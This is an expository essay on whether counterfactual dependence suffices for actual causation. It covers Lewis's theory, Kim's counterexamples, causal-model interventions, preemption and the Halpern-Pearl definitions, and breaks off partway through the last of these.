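# Is Counterfactual Dependence Enough for Causation? The Dependence Principle and the Definitions That Violate It

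## What the dependence principle says

According to the dependence principle, if an effect would not have occurred had a single event been different, that event is a cause of the effect. The principle is about actual causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it caused. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window and the window shatters. Nobody else is throwing anything, so the window would not have shattered without her throw. The shattering therefore depends counterfactually on the throw, and under the principle this dependence is enough to make the throw a cause of the shattering.

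Claims of actual causation are about single cases. "Smoking causes cancer" is instead about a general tendency, and it can be true even if a particular smoker's cancer had another cause.

David Hume stated the idea behind the principle in 1748, in the second of his two definitions of a cause: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Hume never developed this definition, and neither did later empiricists, chiefly because they found sentences about unrealised possibilities obscure. Around 1970 Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis supplied a theory of when such sentences are true. On Lewis's version, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some possible world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A and without C. It is also trivially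 true when A is impossible. Lewis's *Causation* (1973) then built a theory of causation on these conditionals, and most later counterfactual theories descend from it. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther reject the counterfactual approach in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, but they too describe the sufficiency of dependence as the starting point of many counterfactual theories.

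### Causal models

Much of the recent literature states the principle in terms of causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made the standard tool for the subject. A model contains variables, each with a range of possible values. For the window, let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, and let WS be 1 if the window shatters and 0 if it does not. A further variable, U, stands for whatever led Suzy to throw or to refrain. Each variable whose value the model explains has an equation:

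ST = U

WS = ST

In each equation, the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, so the second equation makes the shattering a result of the throw, not the reverse. U has no equation because its causes lie outside the model. A context assigns a value to every such outside variable. In the context U = 1, the first equation gives ST = 1 and the second gives WS = 1, so Suzy throws and the window shatters. If the equations contain no loops, one can solve them in order like this, and each context has exactly one solution.

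To find out what would have happened without the throw, we perform an intervention. Setting ST to 0, written ST ← 0, means replacing the equation ST = U with ST = 0 and leaving everything else unchanged, including the context. WS = ST still holds, so WS is now 0 and the window survives. The shattering therefore depends on the throw.

Intervening on the window instead, by setting WS ← 0, removes the equation WS = ST but leaves ST = U in place, so Suzy still throws and the window stays whole. Her throw does not depend on the shattering, because an intervention on a variable can change what is downstream of it but nothing upstream.

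### The formal statement

Sander Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the sufficiency of dependence a cornerstone of the counterfactual approach and gives it a formal statement, which in slightly rearranged form is this:

Suppose (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ Y = y. If (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] Y ≠ y for some value x′, then X = x causes Y = y in (M, u).

M is a causal model and u is a context, and together they determine everything that happens. The sign ⊨ means "it is true in this model and context that", and ∧ means "and". Capital letters are variables, and small letters are their values. The first sentence therefore requires that the candidate cause and the effect both actually occurred. The square brackets hold an intervention, so [X ← x′] Y ≠ y means "if X were set to x′, Y would have some value other than y". In full, the principle is that if X is in fact x and Y is in fact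 y, and setting X to some other value would make Y differ from y, then X's being x caused Y's being y. In the window case, X is ST, Y is WS, both actual values are 1, and x′ is 0.

The word "some" matters when a variable has more than two values. Beckers adapts an example of Joseph Halpern and Pearl's in which a train heads for a point where two tracks rejoin. Let T be 0 if the train takes the left-hand track, 1 if it takes the right-hand track, and 2 if it breaks down and takes neither. The train arrives unless T is 2, and in fact it takes the right-hand track. Setting T to 0 makes no difference to the arrival, but setting T to 2 prevents it. The principle requires only one value that prevents the arrival, so the train's taking the right-hand track was a cause of its arrival. Readers who take this to mean "the right-hand track rather than the left" will think it false, and it is false with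 that contrast.

The description of the effect matters just as much. In another of Halpern and Pearl's cases, heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and a forest catches fire in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. Let F be 0 for no fire, 1 for a fire in May and 2 for a fire in June. F = 2 depends on the rain, so the rain caused the June fire. Whether there is a fire at all (F = 1 or F = 2) does not depend on the rain. Beckers finds both results sensible, because the rain delayed the fire and it would be odd to say that it caused the forest to burn. The principle implies that the rain caused the June fire, but it does not settle whether the rain caused the forest to burn at all.

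X in the formal statement is a single variable, and Beckers, following Halpern, restricts the principle to that case.

### Why dependence is not necessary

The principle runs in one direction only, from dependence to causation. The standard proof that the converse fails is a case of preemption, in which one event brings about the effect and a backup would have done so otherwise. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim well. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, and Halpern and Pearl's model of it has five variables: ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for the two rocks hitting, and BS for the bottle shattering. Both throws occur. The other three equations are:

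SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = BH ∨ SH

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Solving the equations, first as things actually went and then after various interventions, gives these values:

| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
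| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SH ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 and BH ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle and shattered it. The shattering therefore does not depend on Suzy's throw, even though her throw plainly caused it. It also does not depend on Billy's throw, which plainly did not cause it. A theory that equated causation with dependence would imply that neither child broke the bottle.

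Lewis's remedy was to count one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences links them, even where the last event does not depend on the first. This works when the backup drops out early. Suppose Billy stands ready but will throw only if Suzy does not. Let BT now stand for his readiness, so that the equation for his rock becomes BH = BT ∧ ¬ST. Suzy's rock hitting the bottle depends on her throw. The shattering depends on her rock hitting, because with SH set to 0, Suzy has still thrown, Billy has still held back, and the bottle stays intact. A chain of dependences therefore links her throw to the shattering. When both children throw, the shattering no longer depends on Suzy's rock hitting, because Billy's rock would hit the bottle if hers did not, as the fourth row of the table shows. John Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, points out that the shattering does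 not depend on any event in Suzy's process, at any stage of her rock's flight.

The last row of the table contains the idea behind many later definitions. Billy's rock did not actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed by setting BH to 0 and then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. The shattering therefore depends on her throw once BH is held fixed, a dependence that Billy's backup throw had hidden. The set of variables held fixed in such a test is the witness, here just BH. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause, because as long as Suzy's rock hits, as it actually did, the bottle shatters whatever he does. In current usage, a but-for cause is an event on which the effect depends with nothing else held fixed, so *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes Suzy's throw as an actual cause of the shattering but not a but-for cause.

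Definitions differ over which witnesses to allow, and the dependence principle does not settle that. It specifies a class of events that any definition must count as causes, but leaves open which other events count.

### Distinct events

Almost every defender of the principle adds two restrictions. The first is that cause and effect must be distinct events. Lewis knew in 1973 that some counterfactual dependence is not causal. If the law of gravitation had contained a different constant, the laws of planetary motion would have been different too, but one law does not cause another. He hoped there would be no such exceptions among distinct particular events.

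Jaegwon Kim (1973), in *Causes and Counterfactuals*, replied with a list of everyday dependences. If yesterday had not been Monday, today would not be Tuesday. If George had not been born in 1950, he would not have turned 21 in 1971. If Kim had not written "r" twice in succession, he would not have written "Larry". If he had not turned the knob, he would not have opened the window. If his sister had not given birth, he would not have become an uncle at that moment. All of these conditionals are true, but in Kim's view none of them describes a cause and its effect. He concluded that counterfactual dependence is too broad to pick out causal dependence.

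Requiring the two events to be distinct removes several cases from the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines events as distinct if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, and neither implies the other. Writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry", and reaching 21 in 1971 implies having been born in 1950, so neither pair is distinct. Monday and Tuesday are excluded for the same reason as the birthday case, if they are events at all, which Kim himself doubted. The knob case is less clear. Kim allows that turning the knob caused the window to be open, but denies that it caused his opening of the window. Whether the requirement excludes this case depends on whether the turning and the opening are one action under two descriptions, or at least overlap.

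The uncle is the hardest case, and the one Kim found most interesting. The birth and the becoming an uncle do not seem to be the same event, or part and whole. Becoming an uncle implies that some child was born, but it may not imply this particular birth. A defender can answer that becoming an uncle is just coming to stand in a certain relation to the birth, and that the word "distinct" was meant to exclude such cases. That seems right about uncles, but it makes the restriction to distinct events depend on a theory of events, which the principle does not supply.

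In a causal model, the restriction becomes a rule about which variables may appear together. In *Counterfactual Dependence Is Not Sufficient for Causation*, Jens Jäger states it as a requirement that every combination of the variables' values be possible. A model with one variable for writing "rr" and another for writing "Larry" violates this requirement. The mathematics allows an intervention that sets the first to 0 and the second to 1, but it is impossible to write "Larry" without writing "rr".

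### No reasoning backwards in time

The second restriction concerns how to read the conditional. Jäger illustrates it with a borrowed book. Last week you promised a friend that you would return the book today, and you did. It seems true that if you had not returned it today, your friend would be disappointed in you. But suppose that you never break a promise. Then one might also reason that if you had not returned the book today, the two of you would have agreed on a later date, and your friend would not be disappointed. With this second conditional, the dependence principle absurdly implies that your returning the book today caused last week's agreement that you would return it today.

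Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, called such reasoning back-tracking. He attributed it to the vagueness of counterfactuals, which people resolve differently in different conversations. On the standard reading, the past stays as it was until shortly before the supposed change, and events then unfold by the usual laws. On the back-tracking reading, we revise the past so that it leads naturally to the change. Lewis thought both readings were legitimate in the right context, and noted that English speakers often mark the back-tracking one with a special construction ("there would have to have been a later date"). The counterfactuals in the dependence principle should be given only the standard reading.

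The words "shortly before" allow time for the events that lead up to the change. Suppose a match lies a foot from the striking surface. If someone had struck it at noon, it would have needed time to cross that foot, so the moments just before noon would have differed too. Lewis hoped there would be no definite fact about how they would have differed, because if those moments depended on the striking in a definite way, that would look like backward causation.

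Without the restriction, the principle would count effects as causes of their own causes, and would count one event as a cause of another when the two merely share a cause. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm. Reasoning backwards, one could argue that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would have been higher, and so there would have been no storm. On the standard reading, if the barometer had not fallen, it would have failed to register the low pressure, and the storm would still have come.

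In 1973, Lewis rejected the simpler option of stipulating that causes precede their effects. The stipulation doesn't help with the barometer, which does fall before the storm. It would also rule out by definition some serious physical hypotheses about backward or simultaneous causation, and it would trivialize any attempt to explain the direction of time by the direction of causation.

Lewis wanted the standard reading to follow from his account of similarity between worlds. A world that matches ours exactly until the moment of change, then departs through one small violation of law, was supposed to be more similar to ours than any world that rewrites the past and rejoins our future. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, John Collins, Ned Hall and L. A. Paul report a serious difficulty that Adam Elga raised in 2000. If we change the positions of a few molecules in a pan after someone has cracked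 and fried an egg, and run the laws backwards from there, the egg almost certainly does not return to its shell. In the resulting world nobody cracked the egg, yet the later history matches ours exactly and there is only one small violation of law. Lewis's measure of similarity therefore does not favour keeping the past.

Collins and colleagues point out that a theory that explains causation by counterfactuals cannot instead tell people to hold fixed everything that is not an effect of the supposed change, because that instruction already relies on causation. The problem does not arise in a causal model, because the equations already have a direction, and an intervention on the barometer leaves the equation for the pressure unchanged.

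### Dependence in a model and dependence in the world

There are thus two principles with similar descriptions. Beckers's is relative to a model. If Y = y depends on X = x in a given model and context, then X = x causes Y = y in that model and context. This is a condition on definitions, and one can prove that a definition meets it or give a model where the definition fails. The other principle is about the world, and Jäger's formulation of it doesn't mention models. Necessarily, if two actual events form a suitable pair, and the second would not have occurred without the first, then the first caused the second. A suitable pair consists of distinct events that also meet any further restrictions defenders have found they need. The principle is stated as a necessary truth because it is meant to form part of an account of what causation is, and this necessity exposes it to counterexamples from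 worlds with quite different contents from ours.

Jäger calls this worldly principle "Sufficiency", which is easy to confuse with the idea of a causally sufficient set, a set of events that guarantees the effect. In the five-variable model, for example, setting BT to 1 guarantees that the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws, so Billy's throw is in one sense causally sufficient for the shattering. But the shattering does not depend on Billy's throw, so Jäger's Sufficiency does not apply to his throw.

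The two versions can give different answers because a model may be inaccurate. For example, a model of the same afternoon could omit Suzy and have the single equation BS = BT. In that model the shattering depends on Billy's throw, so by the model-relative principle his throw caused it. The fault lies in the equation rather than the principle, since the bottle would have shattered without him. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) also treats dependence as relative to a particular model and situation, even while extending it to models in which an intervention need not have a single certain outcome.

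A standard for when a model is adequate to the world connects the two principles. Many theorists, including Christopher Hitchcock and Halpern and Pearl, take each equation to encode a set of counterfactuals. Jäger builds on this by requiring that an adequate model's equations match the true counterfactuals about its variables, leaving out no dependence among them, and that the variables stand for suitable events. He then proves that if this standard is correct and dependence within an adequate model suffices for causation, then worldly dependence also suffices for causation, at least wherever an adequate model without loops contains both events. A counterexample to the worldly principle would therefore count against theorists' model-based definitions, provided those theorists accept the standard.

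Not everyone now draws a sharp line between the two settings. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives one abstract definition of actual causation that applies to both causal models and Lewis's possible worlds, with the permitted witnesses left as a parameter. But the theorem depends on reading the equations only as counterfactuals. A theorist who thinks that an equation must represent a specifically causal connection can accept the principle within models and reject it as a claim about the world.

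## Why many theorists accept the principle

Defenders of the principle seldom argue for it. In *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens survey the main counterfactual definitions of causation, including those of Lewis, Hitchcock, Woodward, Hall, and Halpern and Pearl. All of these definitions start from the assumption that dependence is sufficient for causation, and most theorists accept this as a fundamental principle. By contrast, they usually offer counterexamples, such as preemption, to show that dependence is not necessary. Beckers and Vennekens likewise adopt the sufficiency of dependence as the first principle of their theory.

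The literature nevertheless contains several considerations in the principle's favour, and they differ a good deal in strength.

### Clear cases

In most undisputed cases of causation, the effect depends on the cause. Lewis began from this observation in 1973: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". Kment's *Causation* (2010) gives an everyday example in which Fred makes a tactless remark to Susie on Friday and they fight on Sunday. To find out whether the remark caused the fight, we naturally ask whether they would have fought without it. If they would not have, Kment finds it very compelling to conclude that the remark was a cause.

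In such examples, dependence occurs together with other features that might matter to causation. When Suzy breaks the window, the shattering depends on her throw, but a rock also travels from her hand to the glass and hits it. Someone who thinks that causation requires a connecting process can therefore accept the example too. To test whether dependence is enough by itself, we need cases where it occurs without these other features, and people's judgements about those cases are less uniform.

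Some cases of dependence also don't sound like causation at first. Thomas Kroedel, a philosopher of mind who relies on the principle, imagines bumping into a stranger called Albert in the street. Albert misses his bus and meets his future wife on the next one. They have a daughter, Berta, who dies ninety years later. Without the bump, Berta would never have lived and so would never have died, so by the principle the bump is a cause of her death. Kroedel accepts this. He thinks the bump is one of an enormous number of causes of her death, and that mentioning it sounds odd because it explains so little. That is a reasonable reply, since a remark can be misleading without being false. But it also weakens the appeal to clear cases, because our willingness to call something a cause may likewise reflect only what is worth mentioning.

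### Lewis's definition

In Lewis's 1973 theory, the principle follows from the definition of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the theory out in three steps:

- An event e causally depends on a distinct event c if and only if two conditionals are true: e would occur if c did, and e would not occur if c did not.
- A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which causally depends on the one before it.
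- One event is a cause of another if and only if a causal chain leads from the first to the second.

Now suppose that c and e are distinct events, that both occurred, and that e would not have occurred without c. The second conditional is true by supposition. The first is true because c and e both occur in the actual world, and no other world is as similar to the actual world as it is to itself. So e causally depends on c. The sequence c, e is therefore a causal chain with one link, which makes c a cause of e.

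Lewis needed longer chains to deal with preemption, and they commit him to the claim that causation is transitive. The derivation above uses a single link, so a theorist can reject transitivity and keep the principle, as most have done. According to Beckers and Vennekens, Michael McDermott showed in 1995 that Lewis's definition excludes some causes and admits some events that are not causes. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have shattered it, no chain of dependences leads from either throw to the shattering, though both throws seem to be causes. Other chains connect events that do not seem to be cause and effect. Neither kind of counterexample involves a dependence with just one link, which helps to explain why theorists kept the principle after they gave up Lewis's theory.

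However, deriving the principle from Lewis's definition gives a doubter no new reason to accept it. We judge a definition of causation by whether it classifies events correctly, and Lewis's classifies every event on which another depends as a cause. Anyone who thinks that some of those events are not causes will reject the definition for the same reason they doubt the principle.

### Causes as means

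A more independent argument starts from what causes are useful for. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* traces it to the interventionist approach, which Pearl developed mathematically and James Woodward developed philosophically. On this approach, a cause is a tool that gives someone some control over the effect. If Y = y depends on X = x, anyone who could have set X to the right alternative value could have prevented Y = y. X was therefore a means of controlling Y on that occasion, and if a means of controlling something is a cause of it, the principle follows.

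This argument explains why anyone would want a concept of cause that obeys the principle. Someone who wants to keep the window intact has good reason to care that its shattering depends on Suzy's throw, regardless of the physical process connecting the two.

Kim's example of becoming an uncle poses a problem for the last step. A man who wants to become an uncle can do so only if a sibling has a child. The birth is thus a means to his becoming an uncle, but Kim denies that it causes him to become one. The argument must therefore apply only to distinct events, as the principle does, and we cannot use the idea of control to determine which events are distinct.

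The argument also moves from a claim about variables to a claim about particular events. In the train example, the variable T gives us control over the train's arrival, because setting it to 2 makes the train break down. Someone could grant this and still deny that the train's taking the right-hand track caused it to arrive. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* presents Woodward's idea as the claim that one variable is a cause of another if the second depends on the first in some situation. The dependence principle, however, concerns the variables' actual values. Extending the idea of control from a variable to its actual value is natural, but it requires an extra assumption.

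### Experiments and everyday reasoning

In a controlled experiment, scientists change one factor, keep the other relevant factors the same, and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, they infer a causal connection. Kment traces this procedure to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" and notes that many people regard it as the best way to acquire causal knowledge. Outside the laboratory, people do something similar when they ask whether an event would have happened anyway, a question lawyers call the but-for test.

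Experimenters can conclude that one factor causes another because changing the first makes a difference to the second, even if they do not know how it does so. We would expect this practice to succeed if dependence were sufficient for causation, but also if it were only excellent evidence of causation. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash will usually be right, even though some people with the same rash have a different illness. Similarly, the success of experiments shows that inferring causation from dependence is reliable, but the inference could still have exceptions.

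### Learning and describing a causal model

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers sets examples aside and considers the purpose of claims about causation, which he says is to help people learn a causal model and describe it to others.

Every causal model has a graph in which arrows run to each variable from the variables in its equation. Beckers proves that if Y depends on X in any setting, including one where we have intervened on other variables, then a path of arrows leads from X to Y. He also proves that an arrow runs directly from X to Y exactly when Y depends on X with all the other variables held fixed at some values. So someone who hears that the window's shattering depended on Suzy's throw learns that a path leads from the throw to the shattering, and with enough statements about direct dependence, they could draw the whole graph.

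These theorems are a good reason to study dependence, but they do not show that it is sufficient for actual causation, because being an ancestor is a much weaker relation than being a cause. In the five-variable model of the bottle, arrows lead from Billy's throw to his rock hitting the bottle, and from there to the bottle shattering. His throw is therefore an ancestor of the shattering, even though it did not cause the bottle to shatter. Beckers therefore also needs a definition of actual causation, and the one he gives uses models in which the outcome is not always certain.

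In a nondeterministic model, an equation may permit several values. Beckers's example is a patient who can have either of two treatments, each of which sometimes works. Let X be 1 for the usual treatment and 0 for the other, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The equation for Y permits both 0 and 1, whichever treatment the patient has. The context no longer settles what happens, so Beckers adds v, the actual values of all the variables that have equations. His generalised definition is this:

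Y = y counterfactually depends on X = x in (M, u, v) if (M, u, v) ⊨ X = x ∧ Y = y and, for some value x′, (M, u, v) ⊨ ⟨X ← x′⟩ Y ≠ y.

The angle brackets mean "might" where the square brackets meant "would". Y = y depends on X = x if Y might have been different had X been x′. In a deterministic model without loops, each intervention has only one possible outcome, so this definition is equivalent to the original.

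To work out what might have happened, Beckers keeps the actual result of any chance process whose inputs the intervention does not change. Kment's variant of an example by Dorothy Edgington shows why. You decline to buy lottery ticket 17, and 17 wins. If you had bought the ticket, it would still have won, because your purchase does not affect the draw. But if the organisers had used a different machine, another number might have won.

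Beckers then defines an actual cause as an event on which the effect counterfactually depends in some structural simplification of the model. To simplify a model, we delete arrows, and each deletion must leave no other path between the two variables the arrow connected. An equation that loses an input then permits every value it could have given for some value of that input. The simplified model must also agree with what the equations gave in the actual case. In the bottle example, we can delete the arrow from BH, Billy's rock hitting, to BS, the bottle shattering. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and may or may not shatter otherwise. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the shattering does not depend on it in the original model and every permitted simplification cuts the path between them.

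This definition satisfies the dependence principle. A model with no arrows deleted counts as a simplification of itself, so any event that the effect depends on in the original model is a cause. The same reasoning covers nondeterministic models. The principle is more demanding there, because an effect counts as dependent if it merely might have been different. Suppose the patient has the usual treatment and does not recover. The patient might have recovered with the other treatment, so the definition makes the usual treatment a cause of the failure to recover, even though the model allows the same outcomes for both treatments.

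Kment retells a story by Jonathan Schaffer that makes the difficulty clearer. Merlin casts a spell to turn the king and the prince into frogs at midnight, and Morgana casts one to turn the prince and the queen into frogs. Each spell has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other. At midnight the king and the prince become frogs, but the queen does not. Merlin's spell must have worked and Morgana's must have failed, so Morgana did not cause the prince's transformation.

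Now suppose a model's only variables are whether each spell is cast and whether the prince becomes a frog. If at least one spell is cast, the prince may or may not change. Without Morgana's spell he might have stayed human, so his transformation depends on it, and the generalised principle wrongly makes her spell a cause. If we add variables for whether each spell works, the transformation no longer depends on Morgana's spell, because it did not work and its absence would have changed nothing. The generalised principle can therefore go wrong when a model leaves out the step where chance enters. The usual deterministic version does not face this problem, but Lewis's extension to chance does, because he counted an event as causally dependent on another if its chance would have been much lower without the other. Without Morgana's spell, the prince's chance of becoming a frog would have been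 50% instead of 75%.

### Mental causes and bodily movements

Kroedel uses the principle to argue that mental events cause physical ones. Philosophers have found this puzzling because a full account of why someone's hand moves, in terms of neurons and muscles, seems to leave no causal role for a headache or a desire. The puzzle is hardest for those who think that mental properties are not physical. Non-reductive physicalists hold this view but add that, necessarily, anyone with a mental property also has some physical property that guarantees it. For example, anyone with a headache is in a physical state that guarantees, or "realizes", the headache, and this state may differ between creatures.

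Kroedel has a headache, and his hand moves towards an aspirin. His argument that the first caused the second runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, Kroedel has a headache if and only if he is in one of the physical states that realize headaches.
2. If he had been in none of those states, his hand would not have moved towards the aspirin.
3. So if he had not had a headache, his hand would not have moved towards the aspirin.
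4. If a later event would not have occurred without an earlier one, the earlier event caused the later one.
5. So his headache caused his hand to move towards the aspirin.

Step 3 follows because, given the first premise, the possible worlds in which he has no headache are exactly those in which he is in none of the realizing states. The premises need to mention all of these states, not just the one he was actually in. If we knew only that his hand would have stayed still without that particular state, we could not tell what would have happened in the closest world without any headache, because in the closest world without that state he might have been in another state that realizes a headache.

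Premise 4 is the dependence principle, restricted to causes that precede their effects. The argument does not require dependence to be necessary for causation. Kroedel imagines a hospital patient who reaches for an aspirin because of a headache, while a nurse stands ready to move the patient's hand towards it anyway. The movement does not depend on the headache, so the argument does not apply, but Kroedel can still call the headache a cause on other grounds. *Mental Causation*, a review of Kroedel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that only dependence without causation would be a counterexample to his theory.

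The same kind of argument applies to many properties besides mental ones, and Kroedel discusses a case where the result looks wrong. In it, he holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and electrocutes himself. If the ladder had not been opaque, its makers would presumably have used glass or transparent plastic, which do not conduct electricity, and he would have been safe. The principle therefore implies that the ladder's opacity caused the electrocution, though it seems more natural to say that only its conductivity did.

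One could avoid this result by holding the ladder's conductivity fixed, since a transparent ladder that still conducted would also have electrocuted him. But then we need a rule about which facts to hold fixed, because holding the wrong ones fixed would hide genuine causes. For example, if we hold fixed that a dart was flying toward a balloon, the balloon would have burst even if no one had thrown the dart, but this does not show that the actual throw was not a cause. Kroedel prefers to keep the simple principle and accept that the opacity was a cause, though one with little explanatory value. This is harder to accept than the case of Albert and Berta, where each event led to the next, because the ladder's opacity seems to have played no part in the electrocution.

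For dualists, who think that only laws of nature connect mental states with physical ones, the first premise is false. If Kroedel had not had a headache, his brain might have been the same and one of these laws might have failed, in which case his hand would have moved anyway. He suggests that dualists could take the connecting laws to be harder to break than ordinary laws. A world with a different brain state would then be closer to ours than one where a connecting law fails, so the movement would depend on the headache. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wonders whether a dualist has any reason to believe in such laws except to save mental causation, and notes that some dualists are open to the view that mental events have no physical effects.

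### Dependence as evidence

Kment agrees that people are usually right to infer causation from dependence, but he thinks dependence is only "near-sufficient" for causation. On his account, the inference works because, if the laws of nature are deterministic, all the causes of an event together guarantee that it occurs.

Suppose you bake a cake with ingredients A, B and C, and it tastes chalky. You bake another with only B and C, changing nothing else, and it is delicious. This shows that using B and C in those conditions did not guarantee a chalky taste. But the causes of the chalky taste, taken together, did guarantee it, so they must have included something else, and the only other candidate is A. A detective reasons the same way when everyone except the butler has an alibi. You do not need to know anything about the chemistry of A. You also do not need to bake the second cake if you already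 know enough about B and C to work out how it would taste. In that case, you are reasoning with a counterfactual.

In real cases, the past may guarantee the candidate cause as well as the effect. Fred insults his boss, and a week later his boss fires him. Under deterministic laws, the state of the world before the insult guaranteed the dismissal, whether or not the insult was a cause. Kment therefore asks whether the other facts guaranteed the dismissal in some way that did not go through the insult. To find out, we imagine changing those facts just enough that they no longer lead to the insult, and see whether they still lead to the dismissal. This means considering the closest worlds in which Fred does not insult his boss.

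The method can fail if the change removes something that had another effect. Suppose a certain neuron's firing made Fred utter the insult and also made his hand twitch, so that he spilled his drink on his boss's new suit. Distracted by the spill, the boss did not hear the insult, but a week later he remembered the suit and dismissed Fred. In the closest worlds without the insult, the neuron does not fire, the suit stays clean, and Fred keeps his job. His dismissal therefore depends on the insult, even though the insult did not cause it.

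Kment takes his other counterexample from Peter Lipton. A hydrogen bomb explodes in Detroit at noon, and at 12:03 the pressure wave destroys Ann Arbor. Once the bomb has exploded, only a large violation of the laws of nature could save Ann Arbor, whereas a small one shortly before noon could prevent the explosion. By Lewis's standard of similarity, the closest worlds in which Ann Arbor survives are therefore worlds without the explosion, and in those worlds Detroit is not in ruins the next day. So the ruins in Detroit depend on the destruction of Ann Arbor, even though that destruction did not cause them.

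Defenders can reply that these counterfactuals involve the back-tracking that the principle already excludes. Kroedel, who discusses a similar case about two houses, suggests that a violation of law that shields one place from a blast might count as small, since it affects a single region and breaks the same laws throughout. Alternatively, he would restrict the principle to counterfactuals that do not rely on back-tracking. Causal models avoid the problem, as they did with the barometer. An intervention that saves Ann Arbor leaves the explosion and the ruins of Detroit as they were, and one that removes Fred's insult does not stop the neuron from firing. Kment's counterexamples are therefore a problem for the principle about the world if we combine it with Lewis's account of similarity, but not for the principle about models.

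Kment's reasoning about the cake gives defenders of the principle a better argument than most of them offer. Suppose an intervention could change one event and leave everything else at that time as it was, and that the effect would then not have occurred. Then the other events at that time did not guarantee the effect. So if the effect's causes at that time together did guarantee it, the changed event must be one of them. The argument assumes that we can change the event on its own and that the effect's causes at a single time always guarantee it. Kment allows that the second assumption could fail if causes acted backwards in time or across a gap in time.

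Kroedel's argument does not meet this last condition. His first premise implies that nobody can remove the headache without removing the physical state that realizes it, just as the closest world without Fred's insult is one without the neuron's firing. An opponent who thinks that mental events have no physical effects will say that the physical state moved Kroedel's hand and the headache contributed nothing. If dependence is only evidence of causation, the opponent can accept that the hand's movement depends on the headache and still attribute the movement to the physical state alone. Kroedel can rule this out only if dependence is strictly sufficient for causation.

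## Two matches and one forest fire: why the principle is limited to a single variable

The dependence principle applies to one variable at a time, and the example of a forest fire shows why. Two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the whole forest. Let M1 be 1 if the first arsonist drops a match, M2 be 1 if the second does, and F be 1 if the forest burns. The equation for the fire is F = M1 ∨ M2, and in this case M1 = M2 = 1.

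| Intervention | M1 | M2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M1 ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M2 ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M1 ← 0 and M2 ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fire does not depend on either match alone, but it does depend on the pair, because removing both would prevent it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It differs from preemption because both matches set trees alight, so neither is merely a backup.

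The principle for single variables does not determine whether either match is a cause in this case. A version for sets of variables would imply that the pair is a cause, but the most influential definitions of actual causation differ on whether it is.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl proposed their original definition of causation in 2001 and updated it in 2005. The original appears in the online copy of a conference paper, *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2013), and the update appears in the online copy of the longer journal version, which has the same title (Halpern and Pearl, 2008). *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposed a simpler modified definition, which Beckers has proved equivalent to one that uses causally sufficient sets.

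All three definitions allow a cause to consist of several events. In this subsection X, W and Z are therefore sets of variables, and the small letters are lists of values. The model and context stay the same throughout, so the formulas leave them out. X = x is a cause of Y = y if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and Y = y both actually occurred.
- AC2: X = x makes a difference to Y = y, in a sense that varies between the definitions.
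- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of variables from X meets AC2.

To meet AC2 in the original definition, we must be able to divide the variables that have equations into a witness W and a remainder Z that includes X, and find values x′ and w such that:

(a) [X ← x′, W ← w] Y ≠ y

(b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] Y = y, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z gives the actual values of the variables in Z′.

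Condition (a) tests for dependence after we have set the witness, possibly to values it did not actually have. By itself, it would wrongly count Billy's throw as a cause of the bottle shattering, because if we remove Suzy's throw, the bottle shatters only if Billy throws. Condition (b) rules out his throw by requiring that the effect still occur when we change the witness and keep X at its actual value, even if we return other variables to their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so if we remove Suzy's throw and return BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle does not shatter even though Billy throws.

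The updated definition strengthens condition (b) to cover cases where we set only some of the witness:

(b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] Y = y, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

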